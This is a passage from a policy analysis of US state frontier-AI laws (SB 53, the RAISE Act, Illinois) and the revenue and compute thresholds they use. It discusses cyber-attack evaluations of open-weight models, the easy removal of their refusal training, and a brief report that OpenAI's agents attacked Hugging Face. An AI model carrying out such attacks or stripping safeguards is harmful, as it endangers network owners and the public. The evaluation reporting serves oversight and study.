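Chilson expects the law to discourage large companies outside the AI industry, at the margin, from training frontier models, though few would do so anyway. The revenue test might also lead a startup to prefer several minority investors to one controlling owner, whose revenue would count as the startup's.

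This depends on how heavy the duties are. If a future law required approval before each release and cost a developer $100 million a year, the same arithmetic would widen the range to between $500 million and $700 million. A developer in that range would have a real reason to delay growth, and the French evidence would be much more relevant.

### Challengers and incumbents

Chilson grants that an exemption may keep compliance costs from protecting established companies against new competitors. But he says a threshold can also harm competition in several ways. Companies doing the same work face different costs, and fewer challengers may grow large enough to compete with the leaders. Large buyers can also gain an advantage by moving regulated work to smaller, exempt suppliers.

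Complying with SB 53 probably costs too little for any of these effects to be large. The price of chips is a far bigger barrier to entry than the law. Saving $3 million a year would not help a challenger much against a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, and making the challenger pay that sum would do little to protect the company.

An exempt startup does not have to assess catastrophic risks before a release, and the few weeks this could save may be worth more to it than the cost of the assessment. However, some customers, such as banks and hospitals, may want evidence of safety testing before they buy, so a startup that sells to them may still publish safety information that the law does not require.

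### The startup lobby's case

Groups that speak for startups have opposed even laws that exempt nearly all startups. Transformer reports that the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. In one message, the network warned that overregulation "could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs".

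This claim was hard to support as far as direct duties were concerned, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Assemblymember Alex Bores, its sponsor, said he had sent drafts to the top AI companies it would affect and received detailed comments from some of them. He complained that certain California venture capital groups had declined to suggest changes and then spent money to defeat the bill.

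The case is stronger if it includes indirect burdens. JD Supra's alert on the RAISE Act advises companies that use frontier models to expect new terms from their suppliers, including restrictions on use, duties to report incidents and cooperation with audits. A startup that the law does not cover could still face such terms if it builds on a covered supplier's model, and the revenue test would not prevent this. A startup may also reasonably fear that legislators will lower the thresholds after a law passes. Chilson advises companies that rely on California's exemption to plan as though it will narrow or disappear.

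Supporters of broader duties can reply that a startup should not enter the frontier without basic safety work. Rinehart's highest estimate, which covers a stricter law than California's, is 0.4 percent of a $140 million run. Cost is therefore a weak reason to exempt a company that can fund such a run from writing a safety plan or publishing its test results. This reply is convincing for the duties in SB 53. It would be less convincing for yearly audits or continuous outside evaluation, whose costs are higher and less certain. It would also be less convincing for a compute threshold of 10^25, where the same compliance work would cost 4 percent of a $14 million run.

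### What protects academic research

Academics get most of their protection from the compute threshold. Researchers who study a company's model through its website or API have not trained a frontier model, and most university projects use far fewer than 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by S. 8828, explicitly excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also excludes Empire AI, a consortium that provides shared computing for research in the state. The academic exclusion was already in the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the amendment kept it.

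The exclusion's wording covers only institutions in New York, so a university in another state that offered a frontier model to New Yorkers could not rely on it. It also covers only research, so a New York university that began selling access to its model would probably lose the protection for that business. The exclusion applies regardless of how dangerous the model is.

Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no exclusion for universities, and the revenue test may not spare the large ones. Large research universities can take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and SB 53 counts "annual gross revenues" without defining them or limiting them to commercial income. If a private university in California trained a frontier model, it could owe every duty in the law, while a startup with the same model would owe only the basic ones. It is less clear whether the same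 would apply to the state's own University of California, because the act does not specify whether a "person" includes a public body.

Universities have taken different sides on these laws. The University of California supported SB 53, while a group of technology companies and academic institutions ran advertisements against New York's RAISE Act in late 2025 (Field, 2025, *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, The Verge). The group spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 in a month, and the advertisements may have reached more than two million people.

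### CalCompute

SB 53 is also meant to help academics do more AI research. It would create a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers and startups could use. The consortium would have 14 unpaid members, four of them from universities and national laboratories, and would try to place the cluster within the University of California.

CalCompute is only a proposal so far. The consortium's only task is to write a report on the cluster's design, cost and management, after which the consortium dissolves. This part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it, and the state's Government Operations Agency put the cost of the report at $2.5 million. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the report's deadline.

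By the earlier arithmetic, CalCompute would need about 8,000 H100s to complete one frontier training run of 69 million chip-hours in a year. If 100 research groups shared that cluster equally, each could use 10^24 operations a year, one-hundredth of the threshold. That would be enough for useful research on smaller models, and SB 53 would not apply to any of the groups. If the cluster's managers gave the whole year to one team, the team could train a frontier model, and SB 53 would then apply to whoever trained it.

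### Spin-offs and industry partnerships

University research often moves into companies, and the academic exclusion does not apply there. The table shows how the laws would probably treat four arrangements, each involving a frontier model and a New York or California university with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Arrangement | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| The university trains the model for academic research | Excluded | All duties, if the university counts as a "person" |
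| An independent spin-off with $2 million in revenue trains it | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| A spin-off that the university controls trains it | Unclear | All duties, if the university's revenue counts |
| A company trains it with advice from professors | Depends on the company's revenue | Depends on the company's revenue |

Both laws add the revenue of anyone who controls a developer, so a university-controlled spin-off with almost no sales could count as large because of the university's tuition and hospital fees. New York's act does not specify whether its exclusion for academic research also keeps the university's revenue out of the total. If the university holds only a minority stake, without control, its revenue is not added.

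In New York, a "person" can be a joint venture or a group "acting in concert", so a company and a university that train a model together might count as one developer. The exclusion would protect the university's academic research, but probably not the company's part of the project. A company that already earns more than $500 million a year would have all the duties of a large developer, even if professors had designed the model and the partners planned to publish everything they learned.

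## Which dangerous models the laws leave lightly regulated

The laws' tests spare startups and universities even if they build dangerous models. In SB 53's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, California's legislators acknowledged that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

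According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, would have required the Attorney General to alert the Legislature promptly after concluding that less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would also have had to propose a way to manage the risk, but could not have extended the law to those developers without new legislation.

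Legislators dropped this duty before they passed SB 53. The Department of Technology could mention such a danger in its yearly review of the law's definitions, but it does not have to look for one. New York's regulator can report more broadly, because its yearly reports, which begin in 2028, must include any developments relevant to the act's purposes and any changes it recommends, according to the State Senate's text of the amended act.

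Four groups of models fit the legislators' warning best: models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, open-weight models that other people have modified, specialized biological models, and models from foreign developers with modest revenue. Some models belong to more than one group.

### Capable models below the compute threshold

The compute test excludes any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable it is. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models.

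Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to train capable models, which can put them below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that DeepSeek's V3 became the best open model of its time using a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any Meta model is 5.2 × 10^25 operations, so V3 probably took no more than about 5 × 10^24, one-twentieth of the threshold. DeepSeek soon followed it with R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1.

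Epoch AI also finds that new techniques and better data cut the cost of developing models by about two-thirds each year. If the whole saving comes from using less compute, an ability that took 10^26 operations to develop in early 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in early 2026 and 1.1 × 10^25 in early 2027.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can save even more computation. SB 53's rule for counting operations does not mention those used to build the stronger model. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the U.S. government's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

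Public evaluations rarely show which capable models belong in this group, because they measure capability, not training compute. Models that run on a home computer give a rough indication. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. Epoch AI's finding concerns general performance, so it does not show that such models gain every dangerous ability as quickly.

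### What New York's distillation clause would have covered

New York's 2026 amendment deleted the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. The original act, as published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Because training on a larger model's output counted as distillation, the clause would have covered companies that used a rival's public service to copy its model, as well as companies that distilled their own.

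At $1 per 10^18 operations, the clause's $5 million minimum equals 5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause in effect lowered the compute threshold for distilled models by a factor of 20. Even so, it would have missed several kinds of copy:

- a model as large as the one it learned from, or larger;
- a model that was much weaker overall but kept one dangerous skill;
- probably a model trained by reinforcement learning, with the stronger model grading its attempts instead of supplying answers;
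- a copy of a copy, because the original had to be a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

The act's duties applied only to developers that spent heavily, so the clause mattered mainly for those developers' cheaper models. Suppose a large lab spends $8 million distilling its best model into a small one, then releases it. Under the original act, the lab would have needed a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards for the small model, and could not have released it if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If thieves had copied the weights in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, the lab would have had 72 hours to tell the state.

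The same model is not a frontier model under the amended act, because training it took only about 8 × 10^24 operations. The lab might still have duties if it made the small model by modifying the large one, since the original training compute could then count. Deleting the clause therefore exempted many small models made by large companies from regulation but changed little for startups.

### Open-weight models that other people modify

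Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, but almost no one who does so meets the compute test, because fine-tuning takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. If only a developer's own compute counts, as Chilson reads SB 53, a person who removes a model's safeguards has no duties under the act.

The original developer has duties if the model is a frontier model, because publishing the weights counts as deploying it. But several of SB 53's rules work only while the developer controls the model. The security section of a large developer's framework covers only unreleased weights. A developer must report the critical safety incidents it discovers, but it may never discover what people do with copies on their own computers.

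The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the same loss of control in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

Research in 2025 provided some reassuring evidence about how much danger this adds. For OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of capability for biological risk.

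The 2026 results are more worrying. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack.

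GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether each model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore show that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker than those of the American models, but not whether it can help someone build a weapon. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place, so a copy with them removed could be easier to misuse.

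In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the next version, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An attacker with that ability can exploit a flaw after it becomes public but while most users are still exposed.

Federal policy does not cover the models these laws leave lightly regulated. A voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

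### Specialized biological models

The laws' tests for breadth and training compute exclude models built only for biology. A model that only designs proteins is probably too narrow to count as a foundation model. A lawyer could argue that a model trained on the DNA of thousands of species and used for many kinds of research is broad enough, but the laws would still cover it only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. New York's exclusion for academic research would protect a university even if its model met both tests.

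A developer with only specialized models therefore has no duties under the three laws, not even to report incidents. California's whistleblower rules do not cover its staff either, because those rules apply only to frontier developers. If a frontier model helped an untrained person use a specialized one, a large developer's framework for the frontier model would have to address that risk, but the maker of the specialized model would still have no duties.

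There is less evidence about the danger of these models than about open-weight language models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on questions a chatbot might receive, and AISI warns that its results support conclusions only about hacking. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, the system generated tens of thousands of candidates, some potentially deadlier than known chemical weapons.

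The experiment shows that someone can turn a useful specialized model to a harmful purpose with little effort. But it concerned chemistry rather than biology, and it produced only designs. Making the substances would still take skill, equipment and materials. Newsom's 2024 warning about small specialized models is therefore plausible but not well tested.

### Foreign developers with modest revenue

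The state laws cover foreign companies, at least on paper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. New York's act covers only models with some link to the state, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a similar condition in Illinois. California's SB 53 has no such wording, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state. A foreign developer that only publishes its weights online would have a better argument that SB 53 does not apply to it than one that sells its service to Californians.

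The revenue test then moves many of these developers to the basic tier. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and CAISI reports that the company's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, its revenue will be $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, and it will first count as a large developer on January 1, 2029. Yet investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026.

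Until then, Z.ai would be subject to the basic duties at most, and these carry no civil penalty. Even if they carried one, the states might struggle to collect it from a company with no property or staff in the United States.

The best Chinese models are still weaker than the best American ones but capable enough to matter. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on tests from April 2026. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's computer network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

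| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. In a separate test of building attacks from software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

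These models are also cheaper to run, so a given budget pays for more attempts. AISI reports that, at advertised prices, one run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

### How many months separate them from the frontier

Researchers usually express the gap between closed and open-weight models as a lag, the time from the release of a leading closed model to the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Their estimates range from about four to ten months. The lowest come from Epoch AI's general index and from public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, finds a longer lag on private tests. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests probably measure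 the lag more accurately.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
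| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, general ability | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models for consumer hardware, general ability | Up to a year |

All of these figures compare released models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is larger. The lag may also change. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its July estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

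Even the longest of these lags is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law and bring it into force. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and it took effect almost a year later. Suppose the best closed model gains a dangerous ability in January 2027 and the lag is six months. An open-weight model would have the same ability by July, before a bill introduced in January could normally become law. A law aimed only at the frontier would impose duties on the company that first built a model with the ability, but not on companies that matched it within the year.

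Such a law can still give officials a warning, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, which show roughly what other developers' models may be able to do a few months later. The warning helps only if someone acts on it, and the Attorney General's reporting duty in the July bill was meant to prompt that action.

A model can also trail the frontier and still take more than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, or about 2.2-fold in six months. If the best current model took 10^27 operations, a typical leading model from six months earlier would have taken about 4.5 × 10^26. A developer that matched the older model's abilities by the same methods would be a frontier developer, and its tier would depend on its revenue. If it used distillation or better methods to match them with less than 10^26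 operations, it would have no duties.

### Revenue gaps and compute gaps

The laws therefore have two main gaps, and different amendments would close them. A revenue gap exists when a developer has trained a frontier model but earns too little revenue for the heavier duties to apply. A compute gap exists when a dangerous model was trained with too few operations to count as a frontier model, whatever its developer earns. The table shows how two possible amendments would affect five hypothetical developers, assuming the laws apply to all of them.

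| Developer | Current laws | Revenue test removed | Compute threshold lowered to 10^25 | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign lab with $105 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Basic duties | All duties | Basic duties | All duties |
| Efficient startup with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | Basic duties | All duties |
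| Startup with $50 million in revenue that distilled a model with 5 × 10^24 | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Person who fine-tunes a downloaded model with 10^22 | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Biology company with a protein model trained with 2 × 10^24 | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |

Removing the revenue test changes the result only for the foreign lab, though it would also change it for an investor-funded lab such as Safe Superintelligence if that lab trained a frontier model. It would not affect a model below the compute threshold, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute test.

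How much repealing the revenue test would achieve therefore depends on how many dangerous models from small companies exceed 10^26 operations, which nobody outside the companies knows with confidence. If GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both exceed that threshold, the revenue test may be keeping their makers out of the upper tier. Repealing it would not affect them if both models fall below the threshold.

A lower compute threshold would close part of the compute gap, but to cover the distiller it would have to fall below 5 × 10^24, where it would also cover many harmless models. Covering the protein model would require both a lower threshold and a different definition of covered models. The person who modifies a downloaded model is the hardest case, because no practical compute threshold would distinguish people who remove safeguards from everyone else who fine-tunes. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities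 could cover all of these models in principle, but Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they had no very good answer to this danger.

### Whether society can adapt in time

Supporters of a frontier-only law can reply that the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models gives society time to prepare. Cybersecurity companies can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. AISI describes the lag as a short window for defenders.

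Events in late 2026 challenged this reply but did not refute it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a wave of critical software flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". His best guess was that more people and resources were going into repairs, and he took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. He also expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

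Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. In an article in The Next Web, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article answered that hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as criminals can. Even a hospital that knows exactly which attacks are coming may be unable to replace old equipment in a window of four to seven months.

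Adaptation is harder in biology, because a software update can't protect people from a new disease. But some defenses work no matter who made the model. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would also help against specialized models that the state laws do not cover.

### Liability and criminal law

A small developer that the frontier laws don't cover still has to obey other laws, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave in force. Prosecutors can charge someone who uses a model to attack a hospital, and victims may be able to sue a developer that released the model carelessly.

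These laws deter a company less when the harm it could cause far exceeds its assets. Suppose a startup with $20 million in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the startup can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $2,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50,000 a year would benefit society but lose the startup money. A company with $5 billion in assets would face the full $100,000 expected loss, so it would have reason to buy the safeguard. By this argument, small developers have a greater need than large ones for rules that apply before any harm occurs.

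Victims of a modified open-weight model would also have to show who was responsible. The person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous, and the original developer can blame that person. Under New York's original act, a developer was responsible for harm caused by someone else only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design, security or procedures could have prevented the harm.

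### Whether disclosure would stop a careless developer

Critics of a wider law can also point out that SB 53's upper tier requires little, since a careless company could comply by writing a weak plan and following it. Even without the revenue test, a small lab could still publish the weights of a dangerous model, as long as it also published a framework and a summary of its risk assessments.

This reply is persuasive about companies that do not care what their tests show, but less so about companies that have never tested for dangerous capabilities. To comply, a company would have to set thresholds for those capabilities and test its models against them. If it found a serious danger, it might change its plans. If it hid the result, it would risk being penalized and being reported by its own staff.

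Governments can also test some models without the developer disclosing anything. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and published its assessment about three weeks after the release, by which time anyone could have kept a copy. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. That was early enough to warn the public, but the state laws gave no official the power to delay the release.

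## Which tests can be measured, evaded and kept up to date

To cover more of these models, legislators would have to change the laws' tests, and any new test would have to be practical as well as accurate. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set three criteria for revising its definition of a large developer. A developer should be able to tell, before it trains or releases a model, whether the law will cover it. The determination should be simple, and people outside the company should be able to check it. The enacted law keeps all three as aims for the Department of Technology's yearly review (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

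| Test | Can a developer know in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes, for the current calendar year | Mostly, except for complicated groups of companies | Yes for listed companies; harder for private ones |
| Research spending | Mostly, because the company sets its own budget | No; it must separate AI research from other work | Rarely; public accounts seldom list it separately |
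| Training compute | Mostly, because developers plan large runs | Yes for one run from scratch; no for a model built from other models | Only roughly, without the developer's records |
| Capability | No; only after at least some training | No; evaluations are difficult | Yes, if they have access to the model |

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) is a comment by LawAI, a legal research institute, on a draft by Governor Newsom's expert group. LawAI preferred compute tests to tests of the developer, at least for now, because compute best combined clarity, measurability and verifiability with a link to risk. SB 53's three criteria do not include a link to risk. Revenue is at least as easy to measure as compute.

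### Revenue and the calendar year

Gross revenue is what a company takes in before it subtracts its costs. A developer with $600 million in sales and a $2 billion loss is therefore over the $500 million threshold. The definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack include no method for calculating the total, which leaves room for dispute in cases like these:

- A developer sells $600 million of access to its model through another company's cloud platform, which keeps $150 million. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it counts what customers paid, but $450 million if it counts what it received.
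- A lab earns $200 million from its parent company, which earns $450 million from customers. Adding the two figures gives $650 million, but the group's consolidated accounts would leave out the internal sale and show $450 million.

Most developers are too far from the threshold for such differences to matter. Using the preceding calendar year's revenue has a larger effect. Suppose a California developer with a frontier model earned $400 million in 2026 and then grows quickly.

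| Date | Event | Tier under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The $400 million from 2026 sets the developer's status for the year | Basic |
| March 2027 | Sales since January pass $500 million | Basic |
| June 2027 | The developer releases a new frontier model | Basic |
| January 1, 2028 | Revenue from 2027 now counts | Large |

The developer can release the June model with only the basic report and no published assessment of catastrophic risk. It does not have to add one in January, because the law requires the fuller report only when a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model. From January, however, the developer's safety framework must cover the June model.

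The delay can last from a day to almost a year, depending on when sales pass $500 million. Legislators could shorten it by counting revenue over the latest four quarters, which would have put this developer in the upper tier before June. But developers would then have to check their status every quarter, and their duties could change in the middle of a training run. Under the calendar-year rule, each developer knows its tier for the whole year.

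### Measuring research spending

A company can forecast its research spending better than its sales, but it has more freedom in how it counts that spending. If a researcher receives $10 million in shares, the company might count their value when it grants them, their value when the researcher can sell them, or nothing at all. Two developers can also spend very different amounts on the same training if one owns its chips and the other rents them. Bommasani and colleagues considered monetary cost hard to compare across developers for reasons like these.

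Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill has no compute threshold, so officials would not have to count computing operations, but they would have to decide which expenses belong to which model.

### What counts as training compute

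When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, most experts thought that about 99 percent of a model's training compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that later stages had grown to between 10 and 20 percent. They list several kinds of computing that a law might or might not count, and SB 53 is clear about only some of them.

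| Use of computing power | Treatment in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model | Count |
| Generating synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model | Not mentioned |
| Repeating part of a run after a failure | Not mentioned |
| Trying a training technique that brings no improvement | Not mentioned |
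| Continued learning after release | Not mentioned; may be a material change |

The answers can determine whether a model counts as a frontier model. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and later stages make up 15 percent of the total, that total is about 1.06 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If another developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations on data that took 3 × 10^25 operations to generate, the model is over the threshold only if the synthetic data counts. SB 53 lists what the total "shall include", which leaves open whether other computing belongs in it. The EU is clearer on this point. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a passage in the AI Act's introduction that counts both synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

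Compute thresholds could be harder to apply to a model that learns from every conversation. Counting all the computing used to run it would eventually push even a modest but popular model over the threshold, but counting none of it would exclude training that might make the model much more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds do not cover the computing a model uses to answer questions.

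Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should happen when a frontier model produces a more efficient design for its successor. The successor might take too few operations to train for the law to cover it, even though it would not exist without the larger model. They accept that legislators could settle such questions in a law, but worry that states with the same threshold would settle them differently. A model could then be a frontier model in California but not in New York.

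### Fine-tuning another company's model

The dispute that affects the most companies is over whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train it. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (December 2025), Curl concludes that SB 53 seems to count the original developer's compute. His example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Qwen took more than 10^26 operations to train and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, Airbnb might become a frontier developer. On Chilson's reading, which counts only the computing power a company has itself used, Airbnb would have no duties. Chilson's reading fits the law's definition of a frontier developer better, though a court could disagree.

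Curl's reading would also be hard to apply. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could be sure whether the model exceeded the threshold. But Curl warns that the narrower reading would let companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fine-tune open-weight models and offer the resulting near-frontier models with little oversight.

Curl suggests counting all the compute that went into a model but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. The law would also have to define "substantial AI development business", since a company like Airbnb might employ hundreds of AI engineers. Curl wants the Department of Technology to adopt this solution, but the department can only recommend it to the Legislature.

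Pistillo and Villalobos propose numerical rules instead. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, because they found a measurable gain in performance at about that level. For distilled models, they would assume the developer had saved up to 90 percent of the compute. A model distilled with 2 × 10^25 operations could then count as if it had taken 2 × 10^26. These rules are easy to apply once everyone knows the inputs, but they rely on average savings that may not fit a particular model.

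### Checking the developer's figures

SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state how much training compute they used (it is not among the seven facts in the basic report), so each company decides for itself whether it is covered. Outside estimates can identify models far above the threshold but not those close to it. Given the average error in Epoch AI's estimates from test scores, a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 operations could easily have used anywhere from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26.

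Cloud companies could provide better evidence, since they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. The Biden administration's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties on providers with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the order as evidence that such reporting is feasible, but also finds that no existing compute rule has an independent technical way to verify developers' totals or detect undisclosed runs.

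Revenue is easier to check because companies already record it for tax and accounting, and listed companies publish audited accounts. Outsiders can test a public model's capabilities without the developer's records, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they need the developer to give them access to an unreleased model.

### Splitting the company

A developer cannot avoid SB 53's revenue test by dividing itself into several companies, because the test includes the revenue of affiliates.

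Spending tests need a similar rule, and Ball's 2025 draft law has one. Where a law lacks such a rule, Ball and Ramakrishnan point to methods that courts and regulators use elsewhere:

- In corporate law, courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible when they abuse a company's separate legal status.
- In bankruptcy, courts can combine the assets and debts of related companies.
- In labor law, an "integrated enterprise" test can treat closely connected businesses as one employer.
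- In banking, regulators look at whether companies are under common control.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these methods to work especially well in AI, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier and an attempt to hide such a company would be obvious. That is probably true of a well-known lab that suddenly divides its research budget among several new companies.

Splitting the training may be more effective. SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but has no matching rule for their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues with another 5 × 10^25. At 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26. On Chilson's reading, which spares Airbnb, neither is a frontier developer, and this leaves a loophole for corporate groups. Curl's reading would cover the company that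 finished the model.

A court might close the loophole by treating the two subsidiaries as one developer. This would be easier in New York, where a "person" can be a group acting in concert. California's legislators could close it by amending the law to add up affiliates' compute, as it already does with their revenue. This change would not affect Airbnb unless Airbnb shared an owner with Alibaba.

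### Licensing and timing

Licensing a model from a small lab is harder to prevent. Suppose a technology company with $50 billion in revenue pays an independent lab $100 million a year for exclusive use of the lab's frontier model. If the lab has no other revenue, it owes only the basic duties, and the technology company owes none because it has not trained the model. Courts would have little reason to treat the two as one company, since they really are separate businesses.

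The affiliate rule would apply if the technology company controlled the lab. SB 53 does not define control, so the result could be unclear if the company owned 30 percent of the lab, appointed some of its directors and supplied all its chips. If the company paid the lab more than $500 million a year in license fees, the lab would become a large developer the next January. The company could avoid this by buying shares in the lab instead, because investment is not revenue.

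A developer with revenue close to $500 million could also delay some sales. Suppose it has $490 million in revenue by mid-December and is about to start a $20 million contract. If it delivers nothing under the contract until January, it stays in the basic tier for another year. It would have to delay the service and not just the bill, because under ordinary accounting rules companies generally record revenue when they deliver the service. Delay works only for companies very near the threshold, and a fast-growing one would probably pass it the next year anyway.

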